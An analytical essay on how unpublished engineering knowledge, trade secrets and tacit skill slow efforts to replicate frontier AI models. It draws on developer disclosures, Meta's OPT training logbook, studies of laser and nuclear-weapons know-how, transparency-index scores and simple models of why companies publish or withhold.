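# Trade secrets and unpublished engineering knowledge as a barrier to replicating frontier AI products

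## What has to be known to build an AI product, and what gets published

To build an AI system as good as the best on the market, a company needs computer chips, data, money, engineers and the knowledge of how to use them. Much of that knowledge is unpublished. Some of it is protected as trade secrets, meaning information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Some is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgment that people have not written down or cannot fully write down. Developers (organisations that train AI models) differ in how much they publish, and the leading developers, whose models are among the most capable at a given time, now publish little about their methods. A follower, meaning a developer trying to match another developer's existing system, must find the missing knowledge elsewhere or do without it.

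OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows the difference between being able to use a model and being able to rebuild it. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), opened the model to all paying ChatGPT subscribers and offered it to programmers at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) The long safety document published with it, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), has two short paragraphs on how the model was made. In them, OpenAI says that the training data was diverse and filtered, and that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and scoring, but gives no model size, data proportions or training settings.

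This way of reporting goes back to March 2023, when OpenAI published its *GPT-4 Technical Report*. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, three years earlier, had stated the model's size and itemised its training data. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* confirmed only that GPT-4 was a Transformer (the network design behind most current language models), that it had learned to predict the next token in public and licensed data, and that OpenAI had then used human feedback to shape its answers. OpenAI declined to give further details of the architecture, size, hardware, data or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It also withheld the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). One of the report's main results was that OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's performance from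 far smaller models, but the chart showing this gives each model's compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

Outsiders tried to estimate what OpenAI had not published. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), written the same month, criticizes the lack of almost all architectural detail and uses that chart to estimate that GPT-4 has about 17 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called its weights) and was trained on about 28 trillion tokens of data. The estimate assumes that GPT-4 followed scaling laws published in 2020 and that code is about as predictable as ordinary language. OpenAI's report gives neither number, so it can't be used to check the estimate.

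Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, is no more forthcoming. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages but spends less than one on data and training, and describes the data as "a proprietary mix" of public, private and machine-generated material. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, listed the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as "undisclosed". The successor model, Claude Fable 5.2, went on sale to all users in November, and the commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference between its training summary and the earlier ones. System cards are safety documents and aren't written to teach model building, but a company trying to replicate these models has few other official accounts to use.

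### From raw text to a finished product

A developer starts with data: it crawls the web, licenses archives, generates synthetic text with older models, removes duplicates and junk, and decides how much of each source to use. Slightly more is published about this step than in 2023, because OpenAI now fills in a standard form under the European Union's AI Act. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI selected the highest range for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens", named one large public data set (Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages) and listed GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the sources of synthetic data. It added that experienced professionals had created examples of office work. On the line for the most relevant domain names crawled, OpenAI entered only kinds of site, such as patent repositories and government resources. A company trying to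 replicate the model therefore can't learn from the summary the share of each source, the filtering rules or the thresholds at which a page is discarded.

Architecture is the layout of the network, including how many layers it has, how wide they are, and how its parts pass information to one another. Academic papers that propose a new design usually set it out in equations and compare it with alternatives at small scale, and a competent reader can rebuild it. Leading developers disclose only the family name ("Transformer-style", for GPT-4). But the architecture of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, has to be public because nobody can run the weights without knowing it. The developer of such a model may still withhold its training method and data, as well as the designs it tried and rejected.

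In the main training run, the developer passes the data through the network and adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Runs of this size cost too much for trial and error, so engineers choose the settings on small models and extrapolate. OpenAI fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. L is the loss and C the training compute; b is negative, so the loss falls as compute grows; c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, and it proved accurate. The equation itself was already in the literature. What a follower lacks is the values of a, b and c, which depend on the developer's own data and settings, and above all the training methods that keep behaving the same way as models grow. OpenAI called developing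 those methods a core component of the project and did not describe them. A follower has to train its own ladder of small models and find out whether the curve holds.

After a model has learned from large amounts of text, post-training makes it useful through examples, feedback and reinforcement learning. This part of the work seems to have grown. In 2023 OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams, on average, before and after training on human feedback, and concluded that its exam ability came mainly from the earlier training on text. By 2026 the company was crediting reinforcement learning with its models' ability to reason. Exams and reasoning are different measures, so the comparison is rough, but the sentence or two published on reinforcement learning now covers a larger part of the work than it would have three years ago. The Astra card states that models learn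 to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, but its section on training omits which tasks they practised, how OpenAI graded the attempts and how long the practice went on.

All of this runs on thousands of chips at once, and the software that keeps them working together is a discipline of its own. Engineers must split one model across many machines, notice when a chip fails and restart from a saved copy without losing days. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's hardware, whereas Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* carries the company's statement that it trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. That number sounds more informative than it is. Training compute is roughly

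C = N × p × u × t

where N is the number of chips, p the peak speed of each, u the fraction of that speed the software actually achieves and t the length of the run. With N alone, an outsider cannot work out C. And u is where the unpublished engineering sits: a follower with an identical cluster that reaches a utilisation of 20 percent, against a leader's 40, needs twice as long for the same run.

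Indirect evidence suggests that Anthropic values this kind of knowledge highly. Anthropic fitted Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that detect requests for help with building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure or AI chips, and route them to a less capable model. The company says it does this for safety, because it does not want to speed up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards. Its terms of service also forbid customers to build competing models with Claude. Whether the motive is mainly safety or competition, the restricted topics are a fair guide to where Anthropic thinks outside help would matter.

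Once trained, a model has to answer millions of people at an affordable cost. Companies publish the results of their work on this but almost none of their methods. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises output up to 30 percent faster than the previous version's, at a lower price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, with a fast mode at double the price. Some general techniques for making models faster and cheaper to run are publicly known, such as storing the weights with fewer digits and using only part of the network for each token. But companies rarely disclose which techniques they use, how they combine them, or how much quality they lose, and a price cut could just as well reflect a smaller profit margin as cheaper operation.

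The last layer is the harness, the software around a model that lets it use a browser, edit files or keep notes. This is the easiest part to copy, since customers can see it work. OpenAI's launch post explained how its coding tool, Codex, lets Astra keep searchable notes when a session grows too long for the model to read at once. Cognition, a separate company, was connecting Astra to its own harness on launch day.

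AI developers publish hardly anything about what failed. On its launch page for GPT-4, OpenAI called the training run "unprecedentedly stable" by its own standards, which implies that earlier runs were less stable, but the technical report does not describe them. The report does disclose that parts of a public test called BIG-bench had slipped into the training data, so OpenAI dropped that test from its results. That mistake affected published scores. A company has no such reason to disclose mistakes that waste only chips and months. Releasing a model's weights does not reveal this history either. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, put the compute cost of the final run of DeepSeek-V3 at $5.6 million and noted that this excluded earlier research and ablation experiments, which are trial runs that change or remove one component to see what it contributes. *Securing AI Algorithmic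 Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), sets that figure beside an analysts' estimate of well over $500 million for the company's total hardware spending. The two figures are not comparable, since the hardware serves many models and users. Still, a follower who budgets only for the final run will run out of money during the earlier experiments, long before reaching it.

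A follower may not be able to fill these gaps one at a time, because the best choice at one stage may depend on choices at the others. The machine learning researcher Colin Raffel thinks that semi-isolated teams build many leading models, with one choosing the architecture, another cleaning the data and another doing the post-training. But in *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, Raffel (2025) doubts that the work really divides that way. The best filter for the training text may depend on what post-training is meant to bring out later, and the best architecture may depend on how mixed the data is or how well the architecture suits the chips. Raffel offers these as open research questions. If the dependencies are strong, a leaked description of one stage is less useful to a follower whose other stages differ.

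### Weights, page-sized secrets, recipes and skill

"Stealing AI secrets" can mean taking any of four things, and a follower who gets one may still lack the other three.

Anyone who has the file containing a model's weights can immediately run the model and adapt it without doing any research. A thief could also infer some of the methods used to make the model from its weights, but would still have to learn how to train its successor.

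Some secrets are short enough to fit on a page. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the post-training method that OpenAI named in the GPT-4 report. A rival that learned the idea before its publication would have gained a way to improve every language model it trained from then on, though not a working model.

A recipe is the full set of choices behind a model: data mixture, architecture, settings, order of training stages and engineering fixes. Even if no single choice is clever, a recipe is hard to reproduce because it contains so many of them. A complete training pipeline can take tens of thousands of lines of code.

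Skill belongs to a team and includes knowing which irregularities in a loss curve to ignore and which mean the training run is ruined. A company can own every document its engineers wrote without owning this skill.

The RAND report uses the term "algorithmic insights" for much of this knowledge, defining them as "the novel techniques, methods, or design know-how that materially improve" an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or similar qualities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort them by where they apply: before and during the main run, in post-training, or when the finished model is in use. They count both the idea and its practical implementation, so the term covers both page-sized secrets and recipes. They exclude weights, raw data sets and public knowledge, except public knowledge that a company has packaged into its own implementation. They treat engineering talent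 separately, as something the recipient has to supply. In their account, a stolen recipe is useful only to someone with the chips, data and people to carry it out.

The report's main point is that a company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, while insights are spread across source code, design documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, often in several of these places at once. Some insights could be passed on in a short, casual conversation. The report also found little relation between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to take. The Transformer's attention mechanism is among the most valuable ideas in the field, yet it can be explained over the telephone. These findings are expert judgment, drawn from a workshop and interviews with 20 specialists and a reading of the literature, and the report has no count of actual leaks. Its description of where engineering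 knowledge sits in a company is still hard to dispute.

### The question

Replication means building a system that matches an existing one without receiving its weights. It is one route for diffusion, the spread of a capability or technique from its first developer to others. Other routes include theft and distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

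How much does unpublished knowledge slow a follower that has capable people, can pay for the computing, and lacks only what the leader has not disclosed? A developer without chips will fall behind however much it reads, and so will one whose engineers have never trained a large model, but secrecy is not the cause in either case.

A follower's handicap can show up as a delay, measured in months behind the frontier, the highest level of capability that any model has reached. The public frontier counts only released models, and a leading developer may be further along in private. Anthropic already had a newer internal model when it released Fable 5.2, as thezvi points out. The handicap can also show up as extra compute. The compute factor is how many times more training compute a less efficient developer would need to reach the same score, so a follower with a compute factor of 3 must use 3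 × 10^26 FLOP where the leader used 10^26. The two measures trade off against each other. A follower with enough spare chips can use more compute to make up for much of what it doesn't know and lose little time, while one with the same compute factor and no spare chips has to wait until it has worked out the missing methods.

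## Why a written description is often not enough

A follower that obtained a leading developer's code and design documents might still fail to build an equally good model, because people who write documents leave out much of what they know. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi made the best-known statement of this idea in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that we can know more than we can tell. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Polanyi thought that scientists rely on such abilities, and that students acquire them by working beside someone who already has them.

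Better instructions help only up to a point, since the reader still has to interpret them. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) makes this observation about work in general, and it applies readily to model training. "Lower the learning rate if the run becomes unstable" is clear advice, but an engineer can follow it only if they can already tell an unstable run from one that is merely bumpy.

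A newcomer trying to replicate a frontier AI product lacks both knowledge that nobody has written down yet and knowledge that nobody can write down. If someone later publishes a manual, only the first kind stops being scarce.

### Copying a laser

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) found evidence that a written description is often not enough. The sociologist Harry Collins followed seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had first run one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The device was small enough to study in full, and the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had already made the simpler version could make another in a few days, and it was easy to tell whether a copy worked because it either lased or didn't.

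Collins interviewed people at all seven British laboratories, and later at the North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken in someone who had worked there. Collins traced twelve such transfers, four of which involved somebody moving for a long stay. Two other attempts, to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, failed.

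The writers often could not have filled the gaps in their own accounts. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins later explained one such gap. Builders working from a circuit diagram naturally set the heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a lead up to the top electrode. The lead was then too long, so its inductance (a resistance to changes in current) was too high for the laser to fire. Builders who had seen a working laser copied the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

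Laboratories also spent effort on details that didn't matter. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very fine machining. A British laboratory that took this seriously could not make them, and Collins estimated that it needlessly lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both methods worked perfectly well.

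The papers left out some information because the scientists were competing with one another and kept it secret. Some admitted to answering a visitor's questions truthfully while volunteering nothing, which withheld anything the visitor didn't know to ask about. This makes it hard to say how much of the difficulty came from skill that nobody could put into words.

Collins left open the possibility of building from papers. An American laboratory set out to follow a later article that gave scale drawings and even part numbers, but its members first telephoned the authors, and they changed the electrode material after the call. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, and attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. If model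 training is similar, an hour with someone who has done the work may be more useful than the complete files, and a leaker who has only read the files may be of little help.

### Skill that can die out

The laser was new and the groups building it were small, but *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) reports much the same finding for nuclear weapons design, which had decades of documents and enormous budgets. The article, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), combines the history of weapons programmes with interviews of nearly fifty current and retired weapons laboratory staff.

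Physicists had the basic idea of an atomic bomb by early 1943, and some expected the rest to be easy. In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six theorists could solve the design's theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had around 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on practical problems such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and setting off every part of the charge at the same instant.

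By the late 1980s, nuclear weapons designers had computer programs of up to a million lines to predict how a weapon would behave, but they did not trust the programs alone. They called a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion's yield came within 25 percent of it. Knowing which parts of a program to believe took judgment, and a newcomer with a background in physics needed about five years to become useful. One designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi about trying and failing to put this knowledge into a classified textbook.

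MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the world could partly forget how to make nuclear weapons. If nobody designed or built one for about two generations, the drawings and the physics would survive but designers' judgment might not, and a later team would have to reinvent much of it. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they estimated that the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers and that the number was falling fast. They also noted that Soviet designers had a spy's detailed description of the first American bomb but took slightly longer to copy it than the Americans had taken to invent it, though the Soviet Union also had to produce its own plutonium.

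There is good reason to doubt the weapons designers' claim that computers could not replace experience, since a ban on nuclear tests would have threatened their work. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the minority who favoured a ban did not dispute the role of judgment. An experiment at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is harder to reconcile with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. The laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources, and they produced a design, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. But their work was only on paper, and much of the difficulty at Los Alamos had been in building the bomb.

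A company could lose know-how much faster than a country could. If the people who carried out its last big training run leave, it may do worse on the next one even though it still has every file.

### Where judgment enters a training run

Meta published an unusually full record of one large training run, which makes it possible to look for this kind of judgment in AI. In late 2021, Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, to match GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes the run. Meta also released the on-call engineers' logbook, which is 114 pages long according to a set of technical notes, *OPT-175B*.

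Before starting, the engineers had to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. A rate that is too low wastes compute, and one that is too high may stop the model from learning altogether. Zhang and colleagues mostly copied the settings that OpenAI had published for GPT-3, partly to reduce the risk of instability. They also tested training data on a model with 1.3 billion parameters and removed parts of the Pile, a public text collection, that seemed to cause spikes in its gradients (the values used to update each weight). They had to judge whether results from that small model would hold for one about 135 times larger. The larger model's run became unstable anyway. A later talk about OPT at @Scale, an engineering conference series, included the limits of carrying over results from small experiments among its topics.

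Instability shows up as a jump in the loss. The cause might be bad data, a learning rate that is too high, a rounding problem or a broken chip, and each calls for a different remedy. In the OPT run, the engineers noticed that the loss diverged, the activations (the numbers passing through the network) grew in the final layer, and the loss scale crashed to zero, all at the same time. Meta kept the weights as 16-bit numbers, a format in which very small values round to zero. To prevent this, the software multiplies the loss by the loss scale, S, before computing gradients and divides the gradients by S afterwards. When the gradients grow too large for 16 bits, it lowers S and tries again, so an S that keeps falling is a sign that the numbers inside the network are growing uncontrollably.

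The engineers' remedy was to return to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and continue with a lower learning rate. They still had to pick the checkpoint. One saved too late already contained the trouble, and going back too far threw away good computing. They settled on points where S was still at least 1 and after which the activations shrank again. Early in the run they also tightened gradient clipping, which replaces the gradient g with

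g × min(1, c / ‖g‖)

so that no step uses a gradient longer than c. Lowering c from 1.0 to 0.3 helped.

Anyone can now read these rules for free, but Meta's engineers had to find them during the run, while also trying ideas that worked less well. Resetting the loss scale fixed some divergences but not others. Switching to a simpler optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes) soon made progress stall, so they switched back. Moving to a newer version of Megatron, Nvidia's training software, stabilised the activations and sped up training. The Megatron upgrade is the closest parallel in the record to the laser's long lead, because a description that named the software but not its version would have left out an important detail.

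Hardware faults also led to at least 35 manual restarts over two months, and the team cycled out more than 100 machines. From the difference between those numbers, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the run had restarted automatically at least 70 times. For a manual restart, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines to find the faulty ones, took those out of service and resumed from the last checkpoint.

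All this slowed the run, which needed 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP. On roughly 1,000 chips, each performing up to 147 trillion operations per second, the arithmetic alone would take a little over a month. The run took 56 days by one count and 63 by another, and *OPT-175B* estimates that 52 to 59 percent of the time was productive. BigScience, an open research collaboration, also had to deal with spikes in the loss when it trained BLOOM, a model of about the same size. That run took three and a half months on 384 chips. BigScience added an extra normalisation step, which keeps the numbers entering the network within a steady range.

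A developer also has to judge, many times in a project, whether a better score is an improvement or luck. One of the tests that Zhang and colleagues used had only 56 questions. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

which for p = 0.5 and n = 56 is 6.7 percentage points. Two equally good models could easily differ by ten points on such a test. Scores on this test and two others went up and down unpredictably with model size, and Zhang and colleagues thought the small number of questions was the likely reason. More questions would reduce this kind of noise, but they don't show how much the outcome would vary if the developer trained the same model again. At full size hardly anyone can afford to find out, so engineers fall back on their sense of how much such results usually move.

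Even a published score can be hard to interpret. The team could not reproduce GPT-3's published result on MultiRC, a reading test, by running GPT-3 itself through OpenAI's paid service, which suggested that OpenAI had carried out the test differently.

### What a failed experiment is worth

Because developers rarely publish their failures, a follower that reads every paper will still repeat many of those failures. Suppose there are k plausible ways to fix a problem, only one of them works, and checking each takes one expensive trial. A follower with no other information needs (k + 1)/2 trials on average. If it knows that d of the candidates fail, the average drops to (k − d + 1)/2, a saving of half a trial for every known failure. With 20 candidates and 15 known failures, the follower needs 3 trials on average instead of 10.5.

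Meta wrote in its blog post *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that the experiments behind a large model can in some cases take ten times the resources of the final training run. At that ratio, a follower that could skip, for illustration, half the experiments would cut its total from 11 times the resources of the final run to 6. Meta gave no breakdown or typical figure, but the possible saving is large enough to explain why a developer might keep its failed experiments as secret as its successful ones.

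A list of failures is somewhat less useful to a developer that did not run the experiments. If, as Raffel suspects, the stages of training depend on one another, a data filter that spoiled one developer's model might suit another's. Engineers also learn from watching an experiment fail, and a follower that skips the experiment may not recognise the same fault when it later appears in a different form.

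Selling a product reveals that it can be built. MacKenzie and Spinardi count this among the limits of their argument, because knowing that a task is feasible encourages people to attempt it and helps them decide where to put their effort.

### How much can be written down after all

Lasers and bombs may be a poor guide to AI, because an AI system consists largely of software. Collins heard of a group that built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work and gave up. Copying code exactly is trivial, and Meta released the code for OPT along with the logbook, so a follower starts with much more than a circuit diagram. If its chips or network are different, it still has to adapt what it copies, and it needs people who can tell whether a fault lies in the code or in the machines.

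Training a model is also far easier to observe than a nuclear explosion. The bomb designers complained that instruments placed inside the device, where they most wanted measurements, would stop it from working. Engineers training a model can record the loss, gradients and activations at every step, go back to a checkpoint and change one thing at a time. This should make it easier to find out which details matter and write them down.

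Engineers have already built some of this skill into software. MacKenzie and Spinardi noted that the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge shifts as people systematise a skill or build it into a machine. The OPT engineers restarted their run by hand at least 35 times in two months. Meta later had 419 failures in 54 days while training Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 chips, or roughly one every three hours, but automation handled about 99 percent of them.

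By 2026 this was being taught in a course. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a lecture for people who know supercomputers but may be new to training language models, covers checkpoints, fault-tolerant training and automatic restarts. It presents lessons from runs on the laboratory's own machines as things to do and things to avoid. The teachers can pass on only what they have learned, which leaves out whatever the leading developers have discovered and kept secret. Argonne teaches the course through a day of talks by people who have done the work, as Collins's research would lead us to expect.

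Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, may further weaken the barrier that tacit knowledge creates. An agent can draw on the public logs and manuals, monitor a training run around the clock and test fixes on a small model. A team that has never trained a large model can ask an agent what a collapsing loss scale means and get the answer that Meta's engineers had to work out for themselves. Anthropic restricts such requests in Claude Fable 5, which suggests that the help is useful.

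AI agents are likely to help least where the least has been published. If a fault appears only in clusters of 100,000 chips and the few companies that have seen it haven't published anything about it, an agent has to guess, and checking the guess may require a cluster of the same size.

Relying on agents could also disrupt how people learn from one another. In Ide's economic model, each novice works under one expert and ends up with that expert's skill. Automating entry-level tasks raises output immediately, but it can slow later growth if the best experts then take on fewer novices and more novices learn from weaker experts. This can happen even when the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. Automation can also speed up later growth if it lets the best experts supervise more work and so train more people. Ide's result is theoretical and covers the whole economy, and there is still little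 direct evidence of novices changing teachers in this way. For an AI developer, the danger would be an older generation of engineers with few successors, much as in the weapons laboratories.

To hand skilled work to AI agents, a company has to put its knowledge into files they can read, and a thief can copy those files. Lohn (2026) raised this risk in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Lohn's example was the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on computer chips. It is hard to build even from stolen designs, and keeping it running takes decades of experience held in engineers' heads. As companies reorganise their work around agents, more of that experience ends up in files. Lohn gave no example of a theft of this kind, but the same reasoning applies to AI developers. If a developer's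 agents keep notes on every failed run, the notes will help the developer when experienced engineers leave, but anyone who copies them will also learn which approaches failed without having to pay to discover it.

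## Why developers publish or withhold

A developer could publish its training settings and failed experiments at almost no expense, as Meta did with the OPT logbook, but most choose not to. The most complete measure of what they disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published since 2023. (A foundation model is a large model that serves many purposes, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the third and latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024.

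Each indicator is a one-point question about the company or its flagship model, with notes on what counts as a sufficient answer. Thirty-four questions cover what went into the model, such as data and computing, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as usage rules and incident reports. The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and 30 percent agreed, down from 74 percent a year earlier. The researchers gathered the information themselves for six of the 13 companies they scored, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. AI agents helped with the search, and the researchers checked the agents' findings by hand.

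IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history. Elon Musk's xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Meta fell by 29 points, which halved its score, the French developer Mistral fell by 37, more than two-thirds of its 2024 score, and OpenAI fell by 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little reason to aim for the top.

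The average score fell partly because the researchers changed the indicators for 2025 and raised the standard for several of them. The list of companies also changed. Only nine appeared in both years, and the four scored for the first time (xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba) were all below the average. Two of the nine, IBM and Writer, improved considerably, according to the project website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Facts that a company used to disclose and no longer does are better evidence of a retreat. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported using 6 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute and gave figures for energy and emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these.

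The companies are most secretive about training data, training compute, how customers use the models and what effects that use has. None adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests on which it reports scores. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. The total score therefore tends to overstate how much a follower can learn. Only three of the 100 indicators deal with training methods, and others cover disclosures, such as usage policies, that don't help anyone rebuild a model.

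### What a secret is worth

Simple arithmetic captures much of a company's decision. Withholding an idea pays when

V × T > G

where V is the value of a month's lead, T is the number of months before others find the idea, and G is the gain from publishing it now. Take a training method worth $4 million a month to the only company that has it (all the amounts here are invented). If rivals would need eight months to find it, secrecy is worth $32 million, and the company should not give that up for a paper that brings in $10 million worth of recruits and goodwill. If rivals would find it in two months, secrecy is worth only $8 million and the company should publish.

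No company knows in advance how long its rivals will take to find the idea, T. If the rivals together have a chance h of finding it in any given month, they will take 1/h months on average, which is ten months if h is 10 percent and five if h is 20 percent. A secret is therefore worth less in a field with many capable rivals, unless each month of lead is worth correspondingly more there.

Publishing can also cost less than V × T, because readers may need a long time to get a method working, as the laboratories that tried to copy the TEA laser did. If followers need r months, publishing costs only V × (T − r). With V at $4 million, T at eight months and r at five, that is $12 million, close to the $10 million the paper earns its authors. An idea that fits on a page has a small r, so publishing it gives away nearly the whole lead.

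### Reasons for keeping quiet

OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding technical details about GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge in March 2023 that competition was the more important reason at that point, but that he expected safety to matter more as models became more powerful.

Fear of misuse is hard to weigh among a developer's own costs and benefits, because the harm falls mostly on other people. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, for about nine months, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. This concern is most persuasive for weights, which anyone can run, and for knowledge that is dangerous in itself, such as a way to break a cipher. It is less persuasive for much of the information the index covers. Knowing the share of news articles in a training set is of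 little use to a criminal, though it might help a competitor that takes fewer precautions.

Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet about their training data. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. A precise list of sources would help other copyright owners decide whether to sue. The law firm Goodwin (2025) warned that publishing details of training data exposes companies to more scrutiny over intellectual property, privacy, bias and security. These legal risks apply even to developers with ordinary data sets, so secrecy about data is weak evidence that the data gives a developer an advantage.

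Some companies also hide the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, so that rivals can't train on it.

### Reasons for publishing

Recruitment has probably been one of the largest benefits of publishing. Researchers build their careers on papers, so a company that forbids publishing has to offer them something else. Apple, known for its secrecy, began to publish AI research in 2016, and many observers saw this as an attempt to attract researchers who would not otherwise work there. Papers also give a company a reputation among customers and investors who can't judge the work themselves.

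Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a different commercial case in a July 2024 letter about the company's Llama models. Meta did not depend on selling access to models, so releasing the weights cost it little revenue. It would benefit if other companies built their tools around Llama and made it an industry standard. A year later, in a letter about "personal superintelligence", he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release.

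Most of these commercial benefits come from releasing the weights. A programmer who wants to build on an open-weight model needs the file and a permissive licence but has little use for the data mixture, so a developer can win users while keeping its recipe secret. The index scores fit this explanation. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged 30 points, while IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release weights, averaged 81.

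IBM and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses. Stanford CRFM found that companies of this kind earned about five times as many points as the other companies on questions about what went into their models. Business customers may ask where the training data came from before they sign a contract, which would give these companies more to gain from publishing. IBM also has less of a technical lead to protect than OpenAI or Anthropic, so secrecy is worth less to it.

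### Embargoes and delays

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former employees, reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that its researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. One of the employees said they couldn't imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper today. Google researchers published the Transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI later built GPT on it. A former researcher said that being unable to publish was a career killer.

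An embargo makes sense when a lead loses value over time. Suppose keeping a method secret is worth $6 million in the first month, $5 million in the second and so on down to nothing, and rivals don't find it in the meantime. A paper about it would bring in $15 million today and $2.5 million less for each month of delay. Publishing at once earns the company $15 million, and keeping the secret until it is worthless earns $21 million. The best delay, in whole months, is four, which earns $18 million from the lead and $5 million from the paper, or $23 million in total.

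Developers were already publishing late before 2025. In a 2022 study for the research group Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier estimated delays of four months for GPT-3 and nine months for Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind. Some of that time went into testing the models and writing up the results, so deliberate secrecy explains at most part of the delays. Whatever the cause, outsiders who judged the state of the field by its papers had old information, though a late paper is still much more useful to a follower than none.

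### Are Chinese developers closing too?

Chinese developers have been more open with their methods than the leading American ones. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 reasoning model explained how the company used reinforcement learning and described two approaches that had failed. Alibaba made its name with open-weight models, but in September 2025 it sold access to Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, without releasing the weights. The Transparency Index can't show whether the two companies are becoming less open, because it first scored them in 2025. Their scores, 32 for DeepSeek and 26 for Alibaba, suggest that they were never as open about data and computing as they were about weights.

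The withholding rule gives a reason to expect more secrecy. A follower has no lead to lose, so V is small, and free weights help it attract users abroad who might not otherwise try its products. If it catches up, V rises. But competition within China discourages secrecy, because a company that closes its models may lose users to a Chinese rival that still releases its models for free. One closed model from Alibaba is too little evidence to tell which effect is stronger.

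### Secrecy at a government's request

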